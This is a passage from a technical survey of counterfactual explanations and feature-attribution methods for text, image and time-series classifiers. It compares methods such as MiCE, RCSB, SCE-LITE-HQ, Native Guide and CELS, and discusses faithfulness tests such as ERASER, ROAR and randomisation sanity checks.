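MiCE's editor can change only the masked parts of the text. If the mask misses the decisive word, that word stays in the text, and the search needs a larger mask to outweigh it. A prompted editor is given the whole text and can change words that aren't on the list. Wang, Wang and Feldhus observed that their editors often rephrased entire sentences instead of keeping to the listed words. A bad mask seems likely to harm MiCE's edits more than a bad word list harms a prompted model's, although no study has compared the two directly.

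The editors also differ in what they had learned before editing. MiCE's T5 model learned how labels relate to words during Stage 1, by filling gaps chosen using the gradient. The prompted models could already recognise a positive review or a sports article, so a list of the text's important words added little. This is also an inference. It is consistent with CGG's results on IMDB, where the weakest editor gained the most, and with the losses among the larger Qwen models, but the studies changed too many things at once to confirm it.

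The contrast between MiCE and iFlip comes partly from which results people quote. On IMDB, guidance improved MiCE most clearly by making its edits smaller, and it didn't change the flip rate. Using the important words in iFlip likewise made edits 11% smaller and barely affected the flip rate. In both methods, then, guidance may reduce edit size more reliably than it helps edits succeed. iFlip's 11% reduction is smaller than MiCE's 25–33%, but MiCE's figure is relative to random gaps and iFlip's to the least important words.

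A cleaner experiment would give a prompted editor a text with gaps instead of a list of words. In half of the runs, the gaps would replace the words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other half, the same number of randomly chosen words. The editor, the number of drafts and the stopping rule would stay the same, so any difference in flip rate or edit size would come from using the gradient to select the words. Repeating the experiment on a classifier with reversed labels would show whether the gradient still helps when the editor's own knowledge is misleading.

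## Editing images and time series

Unlike words, pixels and the values in a time series can change by tiny amounts. It is therefore easy to follow the gradient until the classifier assigns the input to another class, but the result usually explains very little about the classifier's decision.

### Adversarial examples

A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the margin between two classes has an average slope of 0.01 per number. Changing one number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the margin by about 0.00004. Changing all of them by this amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin, moves it by

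196,608 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 7.7

With two classes, this is enough to overturn a prediction made with 99.9% confidence, yet nobody could see the difference between the two pictures. (The calculation treats the network as linear, which is only roughly true even for such a small change.) Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

An adversarial example meets the definition of a counterfactual, and it correctly shows that the classifier responds to the faint pattern. But a person comparing the original and altered images learns only that the classifier is easy to fool. The usual distance penalty makes this worse because it favours the smallest change. Limiting the number of changed pixels isn't a general solution either. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that it would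 rule out simple edits such as a change of lighting.

One common remedy is to restrict where the search can edit the image. Another is to restrict what it can put there, using a generative model trained to generate realistic images. Many methods combine the two.

Goldwasser and Hooker use the second remedy. Their generator, G, turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. The search follows the gradient as before, but it changes z instead of the pixels:

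z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z))

Here f is the score to raise and η is the step size. The search can only reach images the generator can produce, which should exclude most faint noise patterns. In one example, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and gave the correct digit a probability of 15%. After 1,000 steps, the stroke at the top left was longer and the probability was 70%. However, encoding and reconstructing the digit had raised the probability to 27% before the search began. An analyst should therefore also run the classifier on the reconstructed original, and count only the changes after that as the counterfactual.

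### Choosing a region and filling it

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) argue that even realistic edits are hard to interpret if they can change any part of the image. In their example, an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by altering its head, its feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell which change mattered to the classifier.

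Their method, RCSB, chooses the region first:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the predicted class.
2. Divide the image into square cells and add up the absolute scores in each cell.
3. Keep the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image, such as 20%.

The cells are necessary because the highest-scoring pixels are scattered. In a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5% of pixels formed specks all over the picture. The top 5% of 16 × 16-pixel cells covered only the squirrel's head.

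An inpainting model, which has learned to restore missing parts of photographs, then fills the region. It starts from a noisy version of the original content and removes the noise over 100 steps. At each step:

1. The inpainting model predicts what the finished picture will look like.
2. The method computes the gradient of the contrast class's log-probability, running the classifier on this predicted picture.
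3. It smooths the gradient over recent steps and divides it by the size of the first one.
4. It moves the region a little in that direction and goes on to a less noisy version.

RCSB runs the classifier on the predicted picture because the classifier wasn't trained on half-finished, noisy images and its gradient on them is unreliable. RCSB uses the gradient first to choose the region to edit and then to steer what goes into it, leaving everything outside the region unchanged.

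Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB on a ResNet50 classifier with three pairs of similar animals and about 2,000 photographs per pair. On the hardest pair, zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), the best earlier method flipped 88.0% of predictions, while RCSB flipped between 94.7% and 99.7%, depending on its settings.

RCSB's pictures were also more realistic by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as another neural network represents them. Lower is better, and RCSB scored 9.5 when it edited a region covering 20% of the picture, against 33.1 for the best earlier method. This comparison favors any method that leaves most of the photograph unchanged. A stricter version, which avoids comparing pictures with their own originals, gave scores of 17.4 and 43.9, though four fifths of each RCSB picture was still untouched.

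### Guided regions against random ones

Sobieski and colleagues also tried regions that didn't depend on the classifier. Some were random brush-stroke shapes, and others were outlines of the animal that a segmentation model drew from a prompt such as "zebra". The table gives flip rates.

| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 20% of the image | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
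| Random strokes, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Integrated gradients, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random strokes, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Outline of the animal, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

On zebras and sorrels, guidance raised the flip rate by 7.5 to 10 percentage points. On the other two pairs it added between 0.4 and 3.3 points, as there was little left to gain. Some of the advantage may come from size, since the guided regions were usually larger than the random ones. The outlines, which use no attribution, did almost as well as the guided regions, though they were often large.

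This is better evidence for guidance than the text experiments provided. RCSB can't write outside its region, whereas a language model can ignore a list of words. The benefit still depends heavily on which attribution method chooses the region. Sobieski and colleagues compared eleven of them on zebras and sorrels, with a region of 20%, and these are some of the results:

| Source of the region | Flip rate | FID |
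|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 98.4% | 15.2 |
| Gradient × input | 97.8% | 9.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 9.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 93.6% | 7.5 |
| LIME | 88.4% | 12.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.1% | 14.1 |
| Occlusion | 86.0% | 13.9 |
| Random strokes, 10–20% | 87.6% | 6.7 |

LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion did no better than random strokes, even though their regions were at least as large. This is probably because the editing step changes pixels along the gradient, so it affects the classifier's output most where the gradient is steep. If so, a high flip rate shows that the region suits this search, but not that the attribution is faithful. Occlusion came last even though it directly measures the effect of covering each patch.

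Restricting an edit to one region supports the narrow causal claim that changing that region is enough to change the prediction when the rest of the image stays fixed. In a photograph of a cat, changing only the paws to look like a tiger's made the classifier predict "tiger", and so did changing only the snout, so neither edit was necessary. Colour, texture and shape can still change together within a region, so the result doesn't show which of them changed the prediction.

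### Combining the two remedies

A 2026 workshop paper, *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, tests the remedies separately and together on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels. The paper's own method creates its mask by first searching without one. It adds up the gradients from that search, smooths the total and discards low values, then searches again inside the area that remains. COUT, in the last column, measures how quickly the class changes as the edited pixels are added to the original image, starting with those that changed most. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that a few pixels account for most of the change in class.

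| What the search changes | Mask | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 99% | 82.7 | 0.51 |
| Pixels | Integrated gradients | 95% | 26.8 | 0.07 |
| Latent code | None | 100% | 70.1 | 0.56 |
| Latent code | Integrated gradients | 100% | 60.2 | 0.53 |
| Latent code | Gradients from a first search | 99% | 48.6 | 0.81 |

The masks didn't help to flip the class, which nearly always flipped anyway. They improved the edits, and the best combination used both remedies.

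Masked pixel edits, in the second row, have by far the best FID, but the paper's own pictures show them as artefacts with no visible meaning. FID stays low when the change to a photograph is almost invisible, so a low score can't rule out an adversarial example. COUT was more informative here, at 0.07.

### A generator that takes the attribution as input

SAFE, a method from 2023, builds the attribution into the image generator. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, in *SAFE*, worked with a classifier that looks at a driving scene and decides whether the car should go or stop. Their generator is part of a generative adversarial network, in which one network draws images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. The generator receives the scene, the contrast class and a Grad-CAM map, s, with values from 0 to 1. Its training loss includes the term

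‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel by 0.5 costs 0.05 if its Grad-CAM value is 0.9, and 0.45 if the value is 0.1. The map therefore works as a weighted penalty and not as a hard mask.

SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 55.1% and 56.4% for two similar generators without a saliency map. Samadi and colleagues didn't test a random map, so the map's content may not account for the whole gain. STEEX and OCTET, two earlier methods that also don't use a saliency map, had higher reported flip rates of 97.3% and 96.1%, but their images were less realistic.

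The edits could also be hard to interpret. To change one decision from "stop" to "go", SAFE removed a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light, though any one of these changes might have been enough.

### Smoothing the gradient

A generator doesn't remove adversarial changes completely, because it can still draw subtle patterns. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, therefore replace the explained classifier's gradient with that of a surrogate, a second classifier that imitates the first but has a smoother gradient. The surrogate's training loss has four parts:

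- a penalty for differing from the explained classifier's probabilities
- MixUp, which uses blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels
- label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence
- adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the surrogate

The search follows the surrogate's gradient through the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, a large off-the-shelf image generator.

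Zeid and Bender compared seven search signals on a ResNet-18 classifier that decides whether a person in a portrait has blond hair. For each signal, they report the share of successful flips that also flip a smoothed classifier, which they take as a sign that the change isn't adversarial, and the flip rate of that smoothed classifier. They don't report how often the explained classifier flipped, but we can infer this from the two figures, which are 44.4% and 28% for the raw gradient. If 28 of 100 portraits flipped both classifiers, and these were 44.4% of the explained classifier's flips, then the explained classifier flipped on 63 portraits. The same division gives a whole number for every signal, so the inference is fairly safe.

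| Search signal | Flips of the explained classifier, per 100 (inferred) | Share that also flip a smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 63 | 44.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 70 | 80.0% |
| SmoothDiff, another smoothing method | 67 | 52.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 65 | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad × integrated gradients | 61 | 29.5% |
| SmoothDiff × integrated gradients | 67 | 34.3% |
| Surrogate's gradient | 83 | 86.7% |

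The last column is biased towards the surrogate, because the smoothed classifier used to evaluate the edits had the same kind of training. The inferred column doesn't have this bias, and the surrogate still did best there. Its gradient changed the explained classifier's decision on 20 more portraits in every 100 than the classifier's own gradient did.

SmoothGrad came close to the surrogate in the last column without a second model. Each percentage is based on about 70 to 80 flips, so the gap between 80.0% and 86.7% could be chance. The surrogate's 13 extra flips are stronger evidence in its favor.

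Integrated gradients barely improved on the raw gradient. This isn't surprising, since the sign of a feature's score doesn't reliably show which way to change the feature. If a feature is below its baseline, its score has the opposite sign to its average slope. Multiplying two attributions can cause a similar error, because two negative scores give a positive product.

### Does a surrogate explain the original classifier?

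As with language models that edit text, any edit that flips the explained classifier's decision is a counterfactual, but the surrogate determines which edits the search tries. The surrogate is deliberately trained to be insensitive to faint patterns, so if the explained classifier relies on them, the counterfactuals will make it look more sensible than it is. Three of the four training terms also appear to use the data's labels, which would make the surrogate more likely to give the correct answer where the classifier makes a mistake.

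Some evidence suggests that serious faults survive. Zeid and Bender trained a classifier on portraits in which nearly all the blond people were women. SCE-LITE-HQ's surrogate-guided search turned blond women into men and gave dark-haired men feminine features without changing their hair. Both edits showed that the classifier was using gender to predict hair colour. Retraining the classifier with these counterfactuals removed 21.6% of its errors, compared with 21.7% for DiME, an older method that uses the explained classifier's own gradient. On microscope images of tissue, where the presence of a tumour was correlated with the hospital the image came from, SCE-LITE-HQ removed 47.9% of errors, while DiME increased them by 3.8%.

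However, if the surrogate was trained on the same skewed portraits, it could have learned the shortcut from their labels rather than from the classifier. A stronger test would train the surrogate on balanced portraits and check whether the search still changed the person's sex. In ordinary use, an analyst should at least report how often the edits flip the explained classifier's decision and how often that classifier and the surrogate agree on the edited images.

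The generator can also make an explanation misleading. Sobieski and colleagues warn against using a generator trained on five billion images to explain a classifier trained on about a million, because the generator may add details absent from the classifier's training data. They instead used an inpainting model trained on the same data as the classifier.

In Zeid and Bender's high-resolution portraits, the search changed eye colour along with hair colour. They concluded that it had found a confounder, since blue eyes and blond hair often occur together. But a generator trained on photographs of people has probably learned the same association, and might change the eyes whenever it changes the hair. Restoring the original eyes and running the classifier again would show whether the change in eye colour affected its decision.

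### Native Guide

Copying from real data is another way to keep an edit realistic. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) replace regions of one photograph with regions from a photograph of another class. They require both regions to show the same part, so a bird's head can only replace another bird's head.

Native Guide applies a similar idea to time series such as heartbeats. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, describe it in two steps:

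1. Find the training example from another class that is nearest to the input. This is the guide.
2. Find the guide's most influential segment and copy it into the same place in the input. If the class doesn't flip, widen the segment and try again.

Suppose a classifier labels a heartbeat normal when its third value is higher than its fourth. The input is (1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1) and the guide, an abnormal heartbeat, is (1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1). Copying only the third value from the guide gives (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1), which is still normal. Copying the third and fourth gives (1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1), which is abnormal.

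Delaney and colleagues measure influence with class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Their network averages each feature map over time before a single final layer, so Grad-CAM would give the same weights up to a constant factor. A poor map makes the copied segment longer than necessary, but it can't prevent the flip, because in the worst case the method copies the whole guide, which already belongs to the other class.

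They compared Native Guide with the objective of Wachter and colleagues on five datasets, using detectors that flag series unlike the training data. On heartbeat data, one detector flagged 50% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method and 16% of Native Guide's. Wachter's method often produced erratic spikes at separate moments, because it treats every time step as an independent feature. Its optimiser didn't use gradients in this test. The detectors disagreed widely, though. On one simulated dataset, they flagged from 0% to 50% of Native Guide's counterfactuals, depending on the detector.

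### CELS and Info-CELS

CELS, from 2023, also copies from the nearest example of another class, but it learns how much to copy at each moment. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *Info-CELS*, describe the original method and an improved version. Each time step *t* has a weight θₜ between 0 and 1, and the counterfactual blends the input x with the neighbour r:

x′ₜ = (1 − θₜ) · xₜ + θₜ · rₜ

The weights start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

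L = λ · (1 − P(contrast class | x′)) + (1/T) Σ θₜ + (1/T) Σ (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)²

where T is the length of the series. The first term rewards reaching the contrast class. The second keeps the weights small, and the third discourages neighbouring weights from differing, so that the edit forms smooth segments.

Li and colleagues call the weights a saliency map. Differentiating the loss shows how they relate to ordinary attributions. Leaving the smoothness term aside, a weight grows when

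λ · (rₜ − xₜ) · ∂P/∂x′ₜ > 1/T

The left side is λ times a gradient × input score with the neighbour as the reference, recomputed as the blend changes. With 100 time steps and λ = 1, a time step has to score above 0.01 for its weight to grow. A time step where the input and the neighbour have the same value scores zero, however strongly the classifier responds to it. The map therefore describes one edit towards one neighbour. An analyst can't use it as independent evidence for the counterfactual, because the counterfactual is made from the map.

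After the search, CELS rounds weights above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, which leaves more of the series untouched. But rounding can undo the flip. If ten moments each have a weight of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the final edit changes none of them. Info-CELS leaves out the rounding. The table compares the methods on seven datasets. Its last two columns give the share of counterfactuals that a one-class support vector machine, a detector of unusual data, flagged as unlike the training data.

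| Dataset | Flip rate, Native Guide | Flip rate, CELS | Flip rate, Info-CELS | Flagged, CELS | Flagged, Info-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 100% | 79% | 100% | 14% | 11% |
| GunPoint | 100% | 68% | 100% | 7% | 5% |
| ECG200 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 18% | 13% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100% | 60% | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| CBF | 56% | 71% | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| BirdChicken | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
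| Plane | 14% | 57% | 100% | 35% | 2% |

Info-CELS removes one line from the CELS procedure, the rounding step, which raised the average flip rate from 67% to 100%. Plausibility also improved, probably because rounding creates sudden jumps where copied and original values meet. With two other detectors, Info-CELS always matched or beat CELS, with several ties.

However, Info-CELS scored lower on sparsity, the share of time steps left unchanged, than either CELS or Native Guide, since any weight above zero counts as a change. On the coffee data, λ = 0.3 was enough to flip the classifier's decision in every case, and higher values increased the classifier's confidence but made the edits larger. The main experiments used λ = 1, so some of their edits were probably larger than necessary.

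Native Guide's 14% on the aeroplane data is odd, because a method that can fall back on copying the whole guide should always flip the class. Li and colleagues blame poor activation maps when there are more than two classes, but the version they tested may instead have stopped widening the segment too early, or used guides that the classifier itself put in the original class.

### M-CELS and several channels

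*M-CELS* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to series with several channels, such as a motion sensor's readings along three axes. Each channel has its own weight at each moment, and the second and third loss terms become averages over the channels. M-CELS also brings back a threshold in a milder form, setting weights of 0.5 or less to 0 but leaving higher weights unchanged.

On seven datasets, M-CELS left more of the data unchanged than three other methods and gave the contrast class the highest average probability. Li and colleagues don't report how often the class flipped, and the average probability can be high even when some individual attempts fail. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found in a small case study that M-CELS usually failed to flip the class. The threshold is a plausible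 cause, since it can still erase a change spread over many small weights.

Methods that take a fixed mask from a separate explainer are sensitive to errors in that mask. Glacier, for example, uses saliency scores to decide which time steps its search may change. According to *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), its performance depends heavily on the quality of those scores. Native Guide avoids this dependence by widening its segment, and CELS avoids it by learning the weights during the search.

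The experiments on Native Guide and the CELS family don't include random masks, so they can't show how much the saliency scores helped. This would be easy to test for Native Guide by starting from a random segment of the guide, widening it in the same way, and comparing how much of the series has changed when the class flips.

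## Testing whether the attributed features drive the decision

One way to test an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those features, its prediction should weaken more than when other features are removed.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for text. Here p is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted, x is the full text and r is the set of highest-scoring words:

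comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the words. A low sufficiency score means the words are sufficient, so the score is easy to misread.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Removing the two highest-scoring words lowers the probability to 0.30, while keeping only those two words gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good results. Removing two random words instead lowers the probability to 0.82, a drop of 0.08, which is 0.52 smaller than the drop from removing the top two. A single random pair might include an important word by chance, so the comparison should average over many pairs.

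Both scores measure a change in probability, and even a large change can leave the predicted class the same. In this example the class flips because 0.30 is below 0.5. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 would give a fairly high comprehensiveness of 0.44, but the review would still be classified as positive.

The number of words to remove is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table compares gradient scores with random ones for their BERT-based classifiers.

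| Task | Comprehensiveness, gradient | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, gradient | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

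Removing the top gradient words lowered the probability 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as removing random words. Keeping only the top words was clearly better than keeping random ones on film reviews, but made little difference on the other tasks. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than the gradient on all five tasks.

### Unnatural inputs

Removing "loved" from "I loved the movie" leaves "I the movie", which is ungrammatical. A classifier trained on complete sentences may respond oddly to it, so a drop in probability could come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of "loved".

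Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

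The same weakness makes the text scores easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when words are missing from a text and changes the classifier's output in response. On medical trial reports, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.15 to 0.61 for gradient scores and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores, without changing the classifier's performance on complete texts. An ordinary classifier has no such detector, but comprehensiveness still depends partly on how it happens to treat texts with missing words.

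### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem is to retrain. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works like this:

1. Compute the attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution was at finding informative pixels.

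They repeated the training five times for each setting. The table gives the new networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, for general photographs (ImageNet), pictures of food (Food 101) and birds (Birdsnap). SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
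| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random scores and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier. This is weaker evidence against gradient saliency than it looks, because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed gradient, which puts a pixel with a steep negative slope at the bottom of the list. When they squared the gradients, which gives the same order as gradient saliency, the ranking became slightly better than random.

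ROAR has a more basic limitation for explaining a particular classifier. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test measures retrained models, so it indicates which features are informative in the dataset more than which ones the original model used. For example, if a loan table records income in both pounds and dollars, and a bank's model uses only the pounds, an attribution that ranks the pounds first is correct. But after that column is removed, the retrained model uses the dollars instead, and its accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing features in increasing amounts to see when accuracy drops.

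### The shape of the removed region

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores attributions partly on the shape of the regions they select. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71.0% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random scattered positions, but only 28.2% accurate when half were removed as a single random rectangle. Presumably a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a bird hidden by the rectangle.

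They then blurred the attribution maps before running the test. The blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, attribution methods and amounts removed.

A small example of theirs shows how a worse explanation can get a better ROAR score. An input has two features, each set by a coin flip, and the correct label always equals the first. An attribution that correctly identifies the feature a model relies on will sometimes select the second, and removing the second feature leaves the label easy to predict from the first. An attribution that selects the first feature regardless of the model scores better because removing that feature always destroys the information about the label, but it reveals nothing about the model.

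This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove.

Better infilling is another response to unnatural inputs. ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR, replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline of the removed region harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD results too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. This teaches the classifier to handle gaps without letting the attribution under test influence the training. Song and colleagues, whose revised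 paper appeared at a 2026 workshop, cite F-Fidelity but didn't test it. They recommend reporting each attribution's score together with how blurry its maps are.

In a counterfactual search, an analyst can blank out the top words, have the editor's language model fill the gaps several times without giving it the contrast class, and average the classifier's probability over the results. Blanking out random words and filling them the same way provides a comparison. The filled-in texts are natural, but the model may often restore the original word or a synonym, which would make an important word look unimportant. Repeating the test with other infilling models would show how much the result depends on this.

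### Randomising the classifier

Unlike removal tests, which change the input, the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) change the classifier. The parameter-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This erases what the network learned, so an attribution that explains the trained network should look very different when computed on the randomised one. A second test compares the attributions of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised them.

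The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced maps that hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

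The outline comes from multiplying the gradients by the input. Black pixels score zero whatever the network's weights are, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the nonzero scores trace the digit even if the gradients are pure noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed integrated gradients without the multiplication and found that the maps did respond to randomisation, which supports this explanation.

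A mask built from absolute attribution scores, like the image regions that Sobieski and colleagues chose with integrated gradients, may partly follow the bright or high-contrast areas of the photograph. An analyst can check for this by computing a second mask from a copy of the classifier with random weights. If the two masks mostly overlap, the first depends little on what the classifier learned.

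#### Criticism of the randomisation tests

A low similarity is easier to interpret than a high one. *Playing the network backward* cites *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) for the finding that similarity can stay deceptively high, because some structure from the input and the scale of the activations survive when randomisation starts at the top. A method can therefore appear to ignore the classifier when it doesn't. For this reason, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. In its tests, SplitLRP's maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

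The choice of task can also affect the result. In a typical photograph, one object fills the middle, and almost any map will highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. A good attribution should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

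Passing the tests doesn't establish much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. For example, a map that assigned scores by hashing the network's weights would pass because its scores would change completely after randomisation, but it would not explain the classifier's decisions.

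### Necessity and sufficiency by restricted search

Mothilal and colleagues test attributions with counterfactual searches, which avoids incomplete inputs altogether. To measure whether a feature is necessary, they let the search change only that feature. To measure whether it is sufficient, they hold it fixed and let the search change everything else. With N inputs and *n* counterfactuals requested for each, the scores are

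necessity = (valid counterfactuals found by changing only the feature) / (n · N)

sufficiency = (share found when every feature may change) − (share found when the feature is fixed)

Only distinct counterfactuals count. High values now mean that the feature is necessary or sufficient, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score.

Their three-feature rule shows what the scores capture. With A, B and C written as x₁, x₂ and x₃, the classifier outputs class 1 when

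0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ ≥ 0.5

At the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is the only feature that can flip the class on its own. With one counterfactual requested, x₁ therefore has a necessity of 1, while x₂ and x₃ have a necessity of 0. But changing x₂ and x₃ together also flips the class, because it lowers the sum to 0.4. The sufficiency of x₁ is 0 because the search finds a counterfactual whether or not x₁ is fixed. Fixing both x₁ and x₂ leaves only x₃ free to change, and changing x₃ can't flip the class, so that pair has a sufficiency of 1.

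#### Results for LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues applied this test to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third for 200 test inputs per dataset. They didn't test gradient-based attribution.

On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and most were below 30%. Searches that could change all the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. The pattern was the same but weaker on Adult-Income, which has eight features. The sufficiency of the top features was near zero on both datasets.

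LendingClub was different because one of its eight features, the lender's grade for each loan, already summarises the borrower's credit risk. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. When the search had to find only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature alone almost always flipped the class. Even so, sufficiency mostly stayed below 20%.

In the hospital data, which has 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. Holding any one of the top three features fixed did not change the success rate, which was 100% when generating one counterfactual and 68% when generating eight.

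Some of these comparisons are uneven. On German-Credit, one is between a search over one feature and a search over 17. On the hospital data, the sufficiency test fixes one feature and leaves 221 free, so almost any attribution would probably score near zero. Mothilal and colleagues also let the top three features change together, which raised necessity, but they didn't compare this with changing three random features.

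The necessity score also falls automatically as the number of counterfactuals rises. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so if the search must find four distinct counterfactuals by changing it, the score can't exceed 25%. The loan grade has seven levels, which leaves six alternatives and limits its score to 75% when the search must find eight. The scores for a single counterfactual are easier to interpret.

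#### Sets of features and the inputs that count

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two properties as probabilities and apply them to sets of features. Sufficiency is the probability of the class given that the features have the stated values. Necessity is the probability that they have those values given the class. Watson and colleagues liken these to precision and recall. If all eight combinations in the three-feature rule are equally common, class 1 occurs for (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which gives:

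| Features equal to 1 | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3/4 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2/3 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 |

x₁ is fairly sufficient by this measure, although the search gave it a score of 0. The search tests whether any change to the other features can flip the class, whereas the probability measures how often such changes flip it.

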